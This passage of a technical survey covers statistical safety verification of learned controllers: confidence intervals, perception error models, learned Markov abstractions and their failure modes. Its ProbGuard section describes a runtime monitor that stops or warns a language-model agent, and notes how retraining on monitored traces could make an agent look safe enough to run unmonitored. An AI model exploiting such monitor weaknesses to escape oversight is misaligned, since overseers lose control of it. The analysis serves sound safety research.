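| 3,000 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0099 |
| 300 | 9 | 0.052 | 0.41 |
| 3,000 | 90 | 0.036 | 0.30 |

When a record of n decisions contains no fatal actions, the limit per decision is about 3/n. The true policy would produce 300 decisions without a fatal action less than once in 9,000 attempts, so the second and third rows are realistic only for safer policies. In the last two rows, fatal actions occur at the true policy's rate of 3%, and the bound approaches 0.263 as the number of decisions grows.

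The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true rate with probability at least 1 − α, whatever that rate is and however many decisions are sampled. The common textbook formula based on the normal distribution doesn't guarantee this. For example, after 30 decisions without an error, it gives an interval from 0 to 0.

*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Simão and colleagues, 2022) uses another guaranteed interval, based on Hoeffding's inequality. It adds a margin to the observed frequency that depends only on the number of samples. For an upper limit at 95% confidence, the margin is 0.22 after 30 decisions and 0.022 after 3,000, while the Clopper-Pearson limits in the table are 0.095 and 0.0010. Clopper-Pearson therefore needs far less data when failures are rare.

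### Sharing the permitted error among many states

A model with many abstract states needs many intervals, and its result is guaranteed only if all of them are correct. With 100 intervals at 95% confidence each, about five could be wrong. The usual remedy is the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the engineer gives each of N intervals a permitted error of α / N, then

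P(at least one interval is wrong) ≤ N · (α / N) = α

This holds whether or not the errors are independent. For 95% confidence that all 100 intervals in a model are correct, each interval needs 99.95% confidence. The upper limit after 30 clean decisions then rises from 0.095 to 0.22.

Dividing the data among more states can raise the failure bound even further. In the ten-decision example, 300 clean decisions in one abstract state give a bound of 0.095 for the whole run. An engineer who suspects that the policy acts differently at each decision might instead use ten abstract states, with 30 clean decisions and a permitted error of 0.005 for each. The bound is then 0.16 at each decision and 0.83 for the whole run.

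Those 300 decisions might come from 30 complete runs without a failure. Applying Clopper-Pearson to the runs gives an upper limit of 0.095 on the probability that a run fails, without a formal model or abstract states. Building a model from samples is therefore mainly useful when whole-run tests are impractical, for example because a failed run would destroy the vehicle. The model also lets an engineer reuse the samples to check other controllers, starting points and time horizons.

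### Perception errors as a random policy

The most informative experiments with estimated intervals concern vehicles that steer by camera. A learned network estimates the vehicle's state from an image, and a fixed controller chooses an action based on that estimate. Many different images can correspond to the same true state, so the estimate varies. The network and controller together therefore act as a random policy over true states:

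π(a | s) = Σ q(ŝ | s), with the sum over all estimates ŝ for which the controller chooses a

Here q(ŝ | s) is the probability that the network gives the estimate ŝ when the true state is s. An engineer can measure it by showing the network images whose true state is known. The controller is a known rule, so it needs no sampling.

Developers already record test results in a confusion matrix, which counts how often the network gives each estimate for each true state. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) shows how to combine this matrix with a controller to obtain a Markov chain of the whole system.

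In *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (2023), Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray applied the idea to a car that must stop before a crosswalk if a pedestrian is waiting and must not stop otherwise. They ran YOLOv3, an object-detection network, on front-camera images from 85 street scenes. Within 10 metres, it recognised 31 of 152 pedestrians. When its maximum speed was low, the car had a probability of about 0.2 of meeting its requirements. Using a separate matrix for each 10-metre band of distance roughly doubled that probability at low speeds.

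Badithela and colleagues describe the version without distance bands as more conservative because it gives lower probabilities of success. But both versions treat observed frequencies as exact probabilities, so neither result is a guaranteed lower bound. For example, 31 of 152 pedestrians were recognised. The Markov chain uses the frequency, 0.20, but the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.14 to 0.28.

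*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) added confidence intervals. It studied an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. The system's network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. The system fails if the aircraft moves more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. The confusion matrices came from 11,108 images, with distance divided into five classes and heading into three.

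When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 4,748 of 7,035 images. It estimated "left" in 2,139 and "right" in 148. Combining these frequencies with those for distance gives the random policy, under which an aircraft on the centre line and pointing straight ahead continues straight with probability 0.61, turns right with probability 0.27 and left with probability 0.12.

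Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to turn the counts into a confidence interval for the failure probability. FACT derives a formula for the failure probability in terms of the unknown transition probabilities, then finds the formula's smallest and largest values over the confidence intervals for those probabilities. The calculation is hard because each unknown keeps the same value throughout the run. FACT could not go beyond a horizon of four steps in two hours, while checking 30 steps of one of the Markov chains with exact probabilities took less than 0.1 seconds.

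The same study tested a filter that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. The filter rejected 18% of the images and raised the accuracy of the heading estimates from 70% to 76%. It also lowered the computed failure probabilities and narrowed their intervals.

### Variation inside an abstract state

A confidence interval for an abstract state covers the average rate over the samples in that state, but the rate at a particular real state may be quite different. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the earlier work on confusion matrices and confidence intervals did not account for this difference.

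In one experiment, a simulated detector detects an obstacle d metres away with probability 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(d − 35))). This probability falls from 0.62 at 30 metres to 0.38 at 40 metres and averages about 0.5 over that range. If an engineer treats the range as one abstract state, more data will narrow the confidence interval around 0.5. With enough data, the interval will exclude the true probability at almost every distance in the range.

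Cleaveland and colleagues build their model in three steps:

1. Divide the continuous states into bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of samples.
2. Compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection probability in each bin, dividing the permitted error among the bins by the union bound.
3. Fit one curve to all the data by logistic regression, which produces an S-shaped curve for the detection probability. In each bin, subtract the curve's lowest value from its highest, and extend the interval by this difference δ at both ends.

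Both ends must be extended because the average may lie anywhere between the bin's lowest and highest detection probabilities. If those differ by at most δ, every probability in the bin lies within δ of the average. In the example, δ is 0.24, so with unlimited data the extended interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.74. This interval is twice as wide as the true range but contains all of it.

The width of the bins is a trade-off. Narrow bins contain fewer samples, which widens the confidence intervals, and having more bins leaves less permitted error for each. It also makes the model larger and slower to check. In wide bins, the detection probability varies more, so the extension δ has to be larger. For a bin from 30 to 32 metres, δ is 0.05 instead of 0.24.

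The main theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − α, the system's true probability of staying safe lies between the lowest and highest values that the model checker computes. This assumes that δ in each bin is at least as large as the real variation in detection probability there, and that the model of the controller and the vehicle's motion includes every next state that can occur.

The proof uses the union bound to show that, with probability at least 1 − α, every confidence interval contains its bin's average. When they all do, the extended intervals contain the detection probability at every real state. The rest of the argument is the same as for Bacci and Parker's ranges. The model includes the real system's behaviour, so its lowest and highest values are valid bounds.

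### The braking tests

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on a car that brakes automatically for a stationary obstacle. When the detector reports the obstacle, the controller chooses no braking, light braking or full braking based on the car's speed and distance from the obstacle. When the detector misses it, the car doesn't brake. A run is unsafe if the car comes within 5 metres of the obstacle.

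The main test used a driving simulator, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle and YOLO11 as the object-detection network. The data for the model came from 500 runs in which the car approached the obstacle at a constant 6 metres per second from about 210 metres away, producing 181,000 image readings. Cleaveland and colleagues then ran 500 separate braking tests from 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, and the car crashed in 330 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the crash probability was 0.62 to 0.70.

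They compared these results with four versions of the model over a range of bin widths:

| How the model represents the detector | Did its safety range contain the true value? |
|---|---|
| Observed frequencies as exact probabilities | Never |
| Clopper-Pearson intervals without the extension | Only with small bins |
| Confidence intervals from the logistic curve alone | Not with small bins |
| Clopper-Pearson intervals with the extension | At every bin width |

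Even the model with exact frequencies gave a range, because grouping states left the car's motion partly undetermined. That range missed the true value, so a model can include some nondeterminism and still be wrong if the nondeterminism does not cover the errors in the detector's probabilities.

The simulated detector gave similar results. Without the extension, the range contained the true value only for very small bins, while the full method's range contained it at every width. Extending the intervals by only 70% of δ was enough, which suggests that the full δ is somewhat larger than necessary. The full method's bounds became quite loose with large bins.

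The simulated detector was a favourable test case because its true detection curve had exactly the shape that logistic regression assumes. The YOLO11 test is stronger evidence because the real curve did not have that shape, but it compared the bounds with the true value for only one starting distance and speed. Bounds that held in that case might fail in others if δ is too small in some bins.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) used a learned policy as the controller. In their main task, an underpowered car must build momentum to climb a hill. One network estimates the car's position from a noisy image, and another, trained by reinforcement learning, selects the throttle. They divided position and speed into 1,008 tiles and collected 100 position estimates in each. In the model, the guaranteed probability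 of success within 200 steps was at least 0.9991 for two starting points a few steps from the goal and close to top speed.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks because Peper and colleagues do not widen the intervals to account for variation inside a tile. Their published algorithm also divides the permitted error among the 11 classes of estimate in a tile but not among the 1,008 tiles, so at 95% confidence per tile, about 50 tiles could have a wrong interval.

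In a simpler task, the guaranteed probability of success was 0.036 with tiles one unit wide and 0.9998 with tiles half a unit wide. Most of the apparent risk with the larger tiles therefore came from grouping states into tiles, not from the system.

### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee can fail if the intervals allow for too little variation within an abstract state. Suppose that, in the version of the ten-decision example where only one small corner of the abstract state leads to the fatal action, the system is in that corner for 0.1% of decisions in testing but 3% in everyday use. An engineer who records 3,000 test decisions can expect about three fatal actions, which gives a failure bound of 0.026, but the true failure probability in use is 0.263.

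More test data of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate. A fitted S-shaped curve might also miss such a small corner and give too small an extension. A large enough extension would let the fatal action have any probability up to 1, making the bound 1. Making the corner a separate abstract state would again solve the problem, but the engineer has to know that the corner exists. Cleaveland and colleagues report that their assumption about δ largely held in their tests, but they leave the theory behind it to future work.

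A sufficient extension protects against differences in where the samples and the real runs fall within a bin, but not against changes in conditions that the abstract state leaves out, such as the weather or the type of obstacle. All the YOLO11 readings came from approaches to the same model of car, so the bounds do not apply to a pedestrian. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the distribution of images stays the same after testing. Peper and colleagues use new data to check whether their intervals still fit a changed environment.

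The samples also have to be independent. In the braking study, each approach produced about 360 readings, roughly 0.6 metres apart. A detector that misses the car in one image may well miss it in the next, so the 181,000 readings could contain much less information than the same number of independent ones, which would make the intervals too narrow. Badings and colleagues' drone method also assumes that the random disturbances are independent and always follow the same distribution, but the engineer doesn't need to know that distribution.

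Outcomes that never appear in the data are another source of error. Peper and colleagues build intervals only for estimates that occur at least once, so their model treats any estimate missing from a tile's 100 samples as impossible. Suilen and colleagues avoid this in their learning method by assuming that the engineer knows which transitions are possible, and each of these keeps its interval even if it has not yet occurred.

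In the taxiing study, TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues left that error out of their confidence analysis. They explain that including unobserved outcomes made the calculation much slower, taking 141 seconds instead of 6 in one case. In a three-step comparison starting on the centre line, including them barely changed the interval.

The difference can be much larger in other states. Suppose the aircraft is slightly left of the line and already points left, so another left turn would exceed the 35-degree limit. Under the observed frequencies, the controller makes this turn with probability about 0.00006, because it requires errors in both distance and heading. But although no left-for-right error occurred in 2,101 images, the probability of that error could still be up to 0.0014 at 95% confidence. The probability of the dangerous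 turn could then be about 0.001, or 15 times higher.

An engineer can cover unobserved outcomes by combining them into a single category with a count of zero. After 30 decisions, their total probability is at most 0.095 at 95% confidence, however many outcomes the category contains. The adversary in the model must then be free to choose the most dangerous outcome in the category. If testing never reached an abstract state, every action there needs a probability range from 0 to 1.

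### What 95% confidence means

If all the assumptions hold, "conservative with 95% confidence" means that at least 95% of repeated experiments, each with new data, would give a valid bound. Peper and colleagues write the guarantee with one probability inside another:

P over data sets [ P over runs (the system is safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α

The inner probability describes how the system behaves when it runs, while the outer one accounts for the chance that the engineer's data are misleading. If a failure bound of 0.01 with 95% confidence is valid, at least 99% of runs are safe, not 95%. If the bound is invalid, the failure probability is above 0.01, and the guarantee doesn't limit by how much.

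The procedure may succeed more than 95% of the time. If the engineer in the ten-decision example records 300 decisions of the true policy, the upper limit falls below the true rate of 0.03 only when three or fewer of the recorded actions are fatal. This happens for 2% of data sets, so the bound is valid for the other 98%. With only 30 decisions, even a record with no fatal actions gives a limit of 0.095, so the bound is always valid for this policy.

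The 95% guarantee applies to the procedure as a whole, not to a particular bound once the data are in. Suppose 95% of a company's candidate policies take the fatal action in one decision out of ten, and the rest never take it. Each candidate makes 30 test decisions. About 4% of the dangerous policies produce a clean record, as do all the safe ones. Because dangerous policies are so common, they make up 45% of the policies with clean records. The engineer calculates a failure bound of 0.63 for every policy with a clean record, but the dangerous ones fail with probability 0.65. The bound is therefore wrong for 45% of these policies, even though the procedure meets its 95% guarantee.

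Choosing among several results also weakens the guarantee. If an engineer tests 20 policies separately at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can be as high as 64%. If the engineer then picks the policy with the lowest bound, that bound is more likely to be one of the wrong ones. To keep the overall chance of error at or below 5%, the engineer can divide that 5% equally among the 20 policies and compute each bound at 99.75% confidence.

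## Stochastic models learned from the policy's behaviour

In the models built from test data so far, an engineer chose the abstract states, such as ranges of distance or tiles of position and speed, and only the probabilities came from the data. In a learned stochastic abstraction, the states can come from data as well. An algorithm groups similar recorded situations, makes each group one state of a Markov chain or an MDP, and estimates how often the system moves from one group to another. This is useful when nobody knows in advance which distinctions affect the policy's behaviour, but the algorithm can group situations with very different risks.

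### Merging histories with similar futures

One family of algorithms starts from the idea that two histories lead to the same state if the system behaves the same way after both. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking*, adapted a 1994 algorithm of this kind to MDPs. Their input is a set of recorded runs, each of which alternates between actions and labels, where a label is whatever an observer can see of the system. The algorithm works as follows:

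1. Arrange the runs in a tree with one node for each distinct history, and count how many runs continue from each node to each next label. In one of the paper's examples, 15 runs continue from the starting node to label B after a certain action and 7 continue to label C.
2. Compare pairs of nodes that have the same label. Two nodes are compatible if every next label follows at a similar rate in both, and if the same is true of their successors all the way down the tree.
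3. Merge compatible nodes by adding their counts together, along with the counts of their successors. A node that is compatible with no existing state becomes a new state.
4. Divide the counts in each state by their total to get probabilities.

Suppose a label follows f₁ times in n₁ visits to one node and f₂ times in n₂ visits to the other. The rates count as similar if

| f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂ | < (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂) · √(½ · ln(2/α))

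Here α limits the probability of keeping two nodes apart when they belong together. Nothing limits the probability of wrongly merging two nodes, which is the dangerous mistake for verification. With α = 0.05, the test would merge a node where the policy failed in none of 30 visits with one where it failed in 14 of 30. If either node has no data for an action, the comparison for that action passes automatically.

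A smaller α makes the test easier to pass and the model smaller. Mao and colleagues choose α by a score that rewards a model for making the recorded runs likely and penalises it for its size:

score = log P(data) − ½ · (number of parameters) · log(number of recorded symbols)

According to one convergence result, the learned model's highest and lowest probabilities for a property converge to the true ones as the number of runs grows. The result requires that the recording process keep trying every action and that the observed history always determine the system's true state. It gives no error bound for any particular number of runs.

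The paper's experiments use a simulated slot machine with three reels, where the player chooses which reel to spin next. The ten-spin version has 1,727 states. From about 181,000 recorded games, the algorithm built a tree of 1.1 million nodes and merged it into a model with exactly 1,727 states. The four-spin version has 437 states, and the algorithm found 436 of them from fewer than 6,000 games.

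### When a merged state hides a danger

Mao and colleagues then changed the machine so that the visible history no longer determined its state. The second reel now had two kinds of bar that looked identical but affected the other reels differently. The third reel showed a bar with probability 0.05 after one kind and 0.30 after the other. The learned models represented both kinds with a single state.

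These models still gave good estimates of the overall chance of winning each prize, but they did much worse on the chance of completing three bars when two reels already showed one:

| Reels that show a bar | Highest true probability | Learned models |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.30 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| First and third | 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| Second and third | 0.30 | 0.08 to 0.09 |

The low figures are roughly averages over the two hidden kinds of bar. If the player spins the first reel and then the second, and both show bars, the average chance of a third is 0.075. A verifier who treats three bars as a failure needs the 0.30, which applies whenever the more dangerous kind of bar is present. The estimate in the middle row is too high instead, so a learned model can overstate some risks while understating others.

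The direction of the error can also depend on the horizon. Suppose one run in ten of the ten-decision example takes place in fog, and nobody records the weather. The policy takes the fatal action with probability 0.3 at each decision in fog and never takes it in clear weather. A model with one state for both kinds of weather, fitted to an unlimited number of ten-decision runs, gives the fatal action a probability of 0.0104 per decision.

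| Decisions | True failure probability | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.097 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.649 |

The model is accurate only at the horizon its data came from. Over a hundred decisions, it assigns a risk of failure to every run, although nine in ten have none. It is also useless as a warning in fog, where the true chance of failure within ten decisions is 0.97 but the model's estimate is still 0.099.

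A state-merging algorithm could in principle detect the fog indirectly. A system that survives its first decision is less likely to be in fog, so the failure rate falls from 0.030 at the first decision to 0.022 at the second. But with α = 0.05, the compatibility test would typically need about 107,000 runs to tell these rates apart. With fewer runs, the algorithm would merge the two decisions into one state.

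### Learned models compared with direct sampling

A learned model is one way to estimate a failure probability from recorded runs, but counting the runs that fail is simpler. *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) compared the two methods on standard verification benchmarks and randomly generated Markov chains, all with known true probabilities. Each method had the same time, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes.

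Direct sampling was significantly more accurate than the learned models. The learned models did well on small systems, such as random chains with eight states, but could be far off on larger ones. For example, in a protocol by which computers elect a leader, the true probability of electing one within a given number of rounds rises in jumps. The learned models gave a smooth curve and were badly wrong for three, four and five rounds, while direct sampling matched the true values.

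Earlier learners chose how much to merge by searching for the setting with the best score, assuming that the score had a single peak. Wang and colleagues also found that on several benchmarks the score rose and fell repeatedly. Their learner uses a genetic algorithm instead. Each candidate assigns every node of the tree to a state, and the algorithm repeatedly combines and alters the candidates with the highest scores. This learner was usually more accurate than the older method given the same time, but direct sampling still beat it.

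Direct sampling contains no merging error, and even when merging is correct, a model may add little. In the ten-decision example, an engineer can estimate the failure probability from 100 runs of the true policy either by counting failed runs or by estimating the rate of fatal actions per decision and computing the failure probability from that rate. The standard error is 0.044 either way.

Neither method handled rare failures. In one benchmark, the event of interest was so unlikely that it never occurred in the recorded runs, and the learned models gave it a probability of 0. Simple counting without a confidence interval also gives 0.

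The 2016 study tests only the learning algorithms of that time, but its reasons for learning a model still apply. A model can be used to answer questions with no time limit, whereas sampled runs always end. It can also help when the system can't be restarted. Wang and colleagues learned models from a single long record of sensor readings in a water-treatment system, and the models gave the next reading an average probability above 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the readings changed slowly, so a model that predicts little change can score well without containing any information about rare failures.

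### Replacing the policy with one that is easier to verify

Neural networks can also define the model's states. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) starts with a policy trained by reinforcement learning in an environment whose equations are unknown. An encoder network turns each real state into a short string of bits, called a code. A second network predicts the probability of each next code, and a third chooses an action from the current code. The three networks train together on recorded behaviour of the original policy. Some bits copy labels such as "unsafe" from the real state, so no code can represent both a safe and an unsafe state.

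The network that chooses actions from codes is a simplified copy, or distillation, of the original policy. The guarantees apply only to this copy, so an engineer who wants to rely on them has to deploy it instead of the original. The copy's action probabilities are available exactly, but it remains uncertain how well the model predicts the next code. On five standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, the copies earned about as much reward as the originals.

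The method measures the prediction error one step at a time. Let L be the total variation distance between the true and modelled distributions of the next code, averaged over the states and actions that occur when the copy runs in the real environment. Let Q(s, a) be the discounted probability of reaching a chosen set of states after taking action a in state s, where reaching the set after t steps counts as γ^t instead of 1. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. If Q̄ is the same quantity in the model, then

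average | Q(s, a) − Q̄(code of s, a) | ≤ γ · L / (1 − γ)

The proof adds up the errors of successive steps. A wrong prediction of the next code changes the result by at most the total variation distance, since the quantity being predicted lies between 0 and 1. The average error is L at every step, because the average is over the long-run mix of visited states, and each further step is discounted by another factor of γ. The total is therefore at most γL + γ²L + γ³L + …, which sums to the bound.

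For total discounted reward, with rewards scaled to lie between −½ and ½, the bound is

(L_R + γ · K · L) / (1 − γ)

L_R is the average error in the predicted reward. K is the smaller of R / (1 − γ) and K_R / (1 − γ · K_P), where R is the largest absolute reward in the model. K_R is the largest difference in reward between two codes, and K_P is the largest total variation distance between the next-code distributions of two codes. Both bounds assume that the system keeps returning to the same long-run mix of states, which is true if runs repeatedly end and restart.

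An engineer can estimate L without knowing the true distribution. At each step, the engineer records 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the code that came next, then averages these values. After 33,423 steps, the average is within 0.01 of its long-run value with 99.5% confidence. But this long-run value is only an upper limit on L, and randomness in the environment inflates it. In the ten-decision example, a perfect model assigns probability 0.97 to survival and 0.03 to failure at each decision. The long-run average is then 0.97 × 0.03 + 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.058, even though the model has no error.

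### How large the measured gaps are

In the 2021 experiments, the measured losses were mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. Delgrange and colleagues write that these values bound the difference between the real system and the model, but the formula first multiplies them by γ / (1 − γ), which is at most 1 only if γ is at most 0.5 and is 99 when γ = 0.99.

*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) improved the training. The earlier encoder tended to give almost every state the same one or two codes, and preventing this collapse took careful tuning. The earlier model also predicted each bit of the next code separately. If one bit marks the goal, another marks danger, and the system moves to one or the other with probability ½ each, separate predictions give a probability of ¼ to reaching both at once and ¼ to reaching neither. The new version lets each bit depend on the ones before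 it and reduces the one-step losses directly. It trained up to ten times faster.

The 2023 paper reports the loss and the discounted probability of failure for one distilled policy per task, with γ = 0.99. The fourth column below gives the 2021 bound calculated from these losses.

| Task | Codes | Measured loss | Bound on the average gap | Failure probability in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 512 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.032 |
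| Driving up a hill | 1,024 | 0.38 | 38 | 0 |
| Swinging up a two-link arm | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64 | 0.002 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13 | 0.070 |
| Balancing a pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53 | 0.035 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so these bounds give no information about the failure probability. The failure probability of 0 computed for the hill task therefore doesn't prove that the car always reaches the top in time. The models may still be much better than the bounds suggest, because the measured loss includes the environment's own randomness. Delgrange and colleagues also compared the total discounted reward in real runs with the model's prediction, which doesn't test the failure probabilities. The difference was 0.04 for the landing task and between 2.2 and 4.3 for the others.

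To be useful, the method would need a smaller loss, about 0.001 to bring the bound below 0.1 with γ = 0.99. The bound is two-sided, so the probability computed from the model may be too high or too low by up to that amount. The computed probability is conservative only if the engineer adds the bound to the probability of a failure or subtracts it from the probability of reaching a goal. With a bound of 0.1, a computed failure probability of 0.032 would become 0.132.

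Even this correction applies only to the average gap over visited states, while verification usually concerns the failure probability from the start of a run. If runs last 20 steps on average, the starting state accounts for one visited state in 20, so the gap there could be 20 times the average. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 at the starting state would require a loss of about 0.00005. The bound is even weaker for rarely visited states.

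Discounting introduces another error. When γ = 0.99, a failure after 100 steps counts as 0.37 of a failure, so the discounted figure is never above the undiscounted probability. The discounted figure is therefore optimistic for failures and conservative for goals. In the ten-decision example, the discounted failure probability is 0.249 and the undiscounted one is 0.263.

### Learning a chain from an agent's traces

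Language-model agents are harder to encode in this way because their situation includes text, tools and a changing environment. *ProbGuard* has an expert write a few yes-or-no conditions and treats each combination of answers as an abstract state. For a household robot that must not leave the stove unattended, the conditions are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. The method learns only the transitions, from how often one state follows another, and does not separate the agent's randomness from the environment's.

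While the agent works, the monitor looks up its current state and computes the probability that it will stay safe from there on. If this falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The tests with household tasks used a simulated robot controlled by the language model GPT-4o-mini:

| Response of the monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
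| Stops the agent below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the agent below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

A second set of tests used a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios and raised no false alarms on safe runs. The warnings came between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds ahead, so some were too late to be useful. With a threshold of 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 75%. These experiments show that the learned chain can help prevent failures, but they don't compare its probabilities with how often failures occur.

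The paper also derives how many traces are needed to make the computed probability accurate to within 0.1 at 95% confidence. The number grows with the square of a factor that measures how strongly small errors in the transitions affect that probability. Household tasks move steadily towards completion, which keeps the factor below about 500, and they require 530 to 100,000 traces. A car stays in the same abstract state for more than 99.9% of steps, which raises the factor to between 10 million and 100 million and makes the guarantee unattainable in practice. For driving, *ProbGuard* therefore uses a weaker guarantee that covers only the monitored property and needs 185 to 1,016 traces.

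All the experiments used 30 traces per task or scenario, so neither guarantee applies to the reported results. Even with enough traces, the guarantee would be two-sided, so a cautious monitor would have to subtract 0.1 from the computed probability of staying safe. The guarantee would also cover only sampling error, and the paper acknowledges that a poor choice of conditions can bias the chain in other ways.

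*ProbGuard* doesn't update its chain while the agent operates and leaves such updates to future work. Updating would add new situations to the chain, but once the monitor has started to intervene, the new traces come from an agent that receives warnings. A chain learned from them could make the agent look safe enough to run without the monitor.

### Which errors smoothing and intervals repair

A chain learned from 30 traces will lack many transitions that can really occur. *ProbGuard* fills these gaps by smoothing, which adds one imaginary observation to every transition that the expert considers possible:

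P(s, s′) = (n(s, s′) + 1) / (n(s) + k)

Here n(s, s′) is the number of recorded moves from s to s′, n(s) is the number of recorded moves out of s, and k is the number of possible transitions from s. The same formula can be written as

P(s, s′) = (1 − ε) · n(s, s′) / n(s) + ε / k, with ε = k / (n(s) + k)

Smoothing is therefore uniform noise over transitions, with a noise level that falls as data accumulate. It has the same weakness, because the result depends on how many alternatives the model lists. Suppose an engineer records 30 decisions without a fatal action in the ten-decision example and treats the five actions as five transitions. Smoothing gives the fatal action a probability of 1/35, so the estimated failure probability over ten decisions is 0.25, which happens to be close to the true 0.263. With 45 more harmless actions in the model, the estimate falls to 0.12.

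When the property has no time limit, as in *ProbGuard*'s requirement that the agent never become unsafe, smoothing alone can determine the result, as uniform noise did for the robot between the door and the staircase. This happens if an agent usually stays in one state and the record contains no exits from it.

Smoothing and confidence intervals both address gaps in the data, but a learned model can be wrong for three separate reasons, and neither technique repairs all of them:

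| Source of error | Effect of smoothing | Effect of confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Too few samples of a transition | Changes the estimate without bounding the error | Bound the error |
| Behaviour that never appeared in the data | Gives it an arbitrary positive probability | Bound its probability if the model includes it with a count of zero |
| Different situations merged into one state | None | None, unless the engineer widens them to cover the differences |

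More data reduces sampling error and makes rare behaviour more likely to appear in the record. It does not correct a wrong merge if the states stay fixed, as the fog example showed with unlimited data. Cleaveland and colleagues' wider intervals for camera-based braking cover variation within a state, but setting them requires knowing how large that variation is. *ProbGuard* is inconsistent about states that no run reached. Its text defines a state for every combination of conditions, but its algorithm keeps only the combinations that occur in the traces.

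When an algorithm chooses the states, confidence intervals computed from the same data may be too narrow. A state-merging learner, for example, groups two histories because their recorded frequencies are similar, and intervals computed from the same counts don't account for the data's influence on the grouping. The engineer can avoid this by choosing the states with one part of the data and estimating the probabilities with the rest, much as DARSY does with its two batches of samples. The intervals are then valid for the average behaviour in each state, but splitting the data doesn't undo a bad merge.

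### Asking a language model about every state

When the environment is small and already has a formal model, an engineer can avoid learning from traces. Gross and colleagues turn each state in the model into a prompt that describes the situation and asks for one action. A parser reads the action from the answer. The method then adds the states that this action can lead to and repeats the process until it finds no new ones. It covers every reachable state without merging any, but it works only for policies that choose each action from the current state alone, with a fixed random seed.

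The tests used five small open language models. In one task, the agent crosses a frozen lake on a 16-cell grid and slips sideways two times in three. Four of the language models fell into the water with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral 7B, had a probability of 0, but it could reach only four cells. Any route to the goal passes through at least seven, so it avoided the water but could not reach the goal.

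An answer that matches no action triggers either an error or a default action. In a task where a taxi must not run out of fuel, the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, gave two such answers, and its verified system had only six states. Its failure probability of 0 therefore depends partly on the parser's default, and applies in deployment only if the deployed system uses the same default.

Running the language model takes up most of the method's running time. In a simplified stock-trading task, Llama 3.2 reached 691 states in 678 seconds, about one second per state. The computed probability of bankruptcy was 0.15. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, did not finish the same task in five hours.

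An engineer could represent the language model without a fixed seed by asking it the same question many times in each state and turning the answer counts into probability intervals. With 300 answers per state, the Llama example would take about 58 hours, and the total permitted error would have to cover all 691 states.

Access to the token probabilities would remove the need for repeated questions, but the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. A checker that follows only the three most likely tokens at each step must check 59,049 texts after ten tokens. It has to leave out the less likely tokens, and the result depends on how it handles their probability. If the kept tokens cover at least 99% of the probability at every step, the omitted texts can account for up to 10% of the total after ten tokens and 63% after a hundred.

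The usual shortcut is to rescale the kept probabilities to add up to 1, which treats the omitted tokens as impossible. In the ten-decision example, dropping every action with a probability below 0.05 would leave only the surrogate, with its failure probability of 0. If the checker instead counts all the omitted probability as failure, it gets the same conservative 0.401 as the contamination model.

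## Errors that depend on history or on a new environment

Every encoding so far bounds the probability that the policy makes an error at a single decision. When a failure requires several errors, its probability also depends on how often those errors occur in the same run. If one wrong action makes the next more likely, all of these encodings, including contamination and intervals, can underestimate the probability of failure.

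### Three wrong actions in a row

Suppose the fatal action in the ten-decision example, now called the wrong action, causes failure only if the policy takes it three times in a row. Two policies each take the wrong action with probability 0.03 at every decision. The first policy's errors are independent. The second takes the wrong action at all ten decisions in 3% of its runs and never in the rest, as might happen if a robot's camera lens were dirty on some days.

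With independent errors, a sequence of three wrong actions can begin at the first decision, with probability p³, or right after a correct action at any of decisions 2 to 8, with probability (1 − p) · p³. The failure probability is therefore approximately

p³ · (1 + 7 · (1 − p)) = 0.0002 for p = 0.03

The policy with persistent errors fails in 3% of its runs, about 140 times as often.

| Policy or model | Fails after one wrong action | Fails after three in a row |
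|---|---|---|
| True policy, independent errors | 0.263 | 0.0002 |
| True policy, persistent errors | 0.030 | 0.030 |
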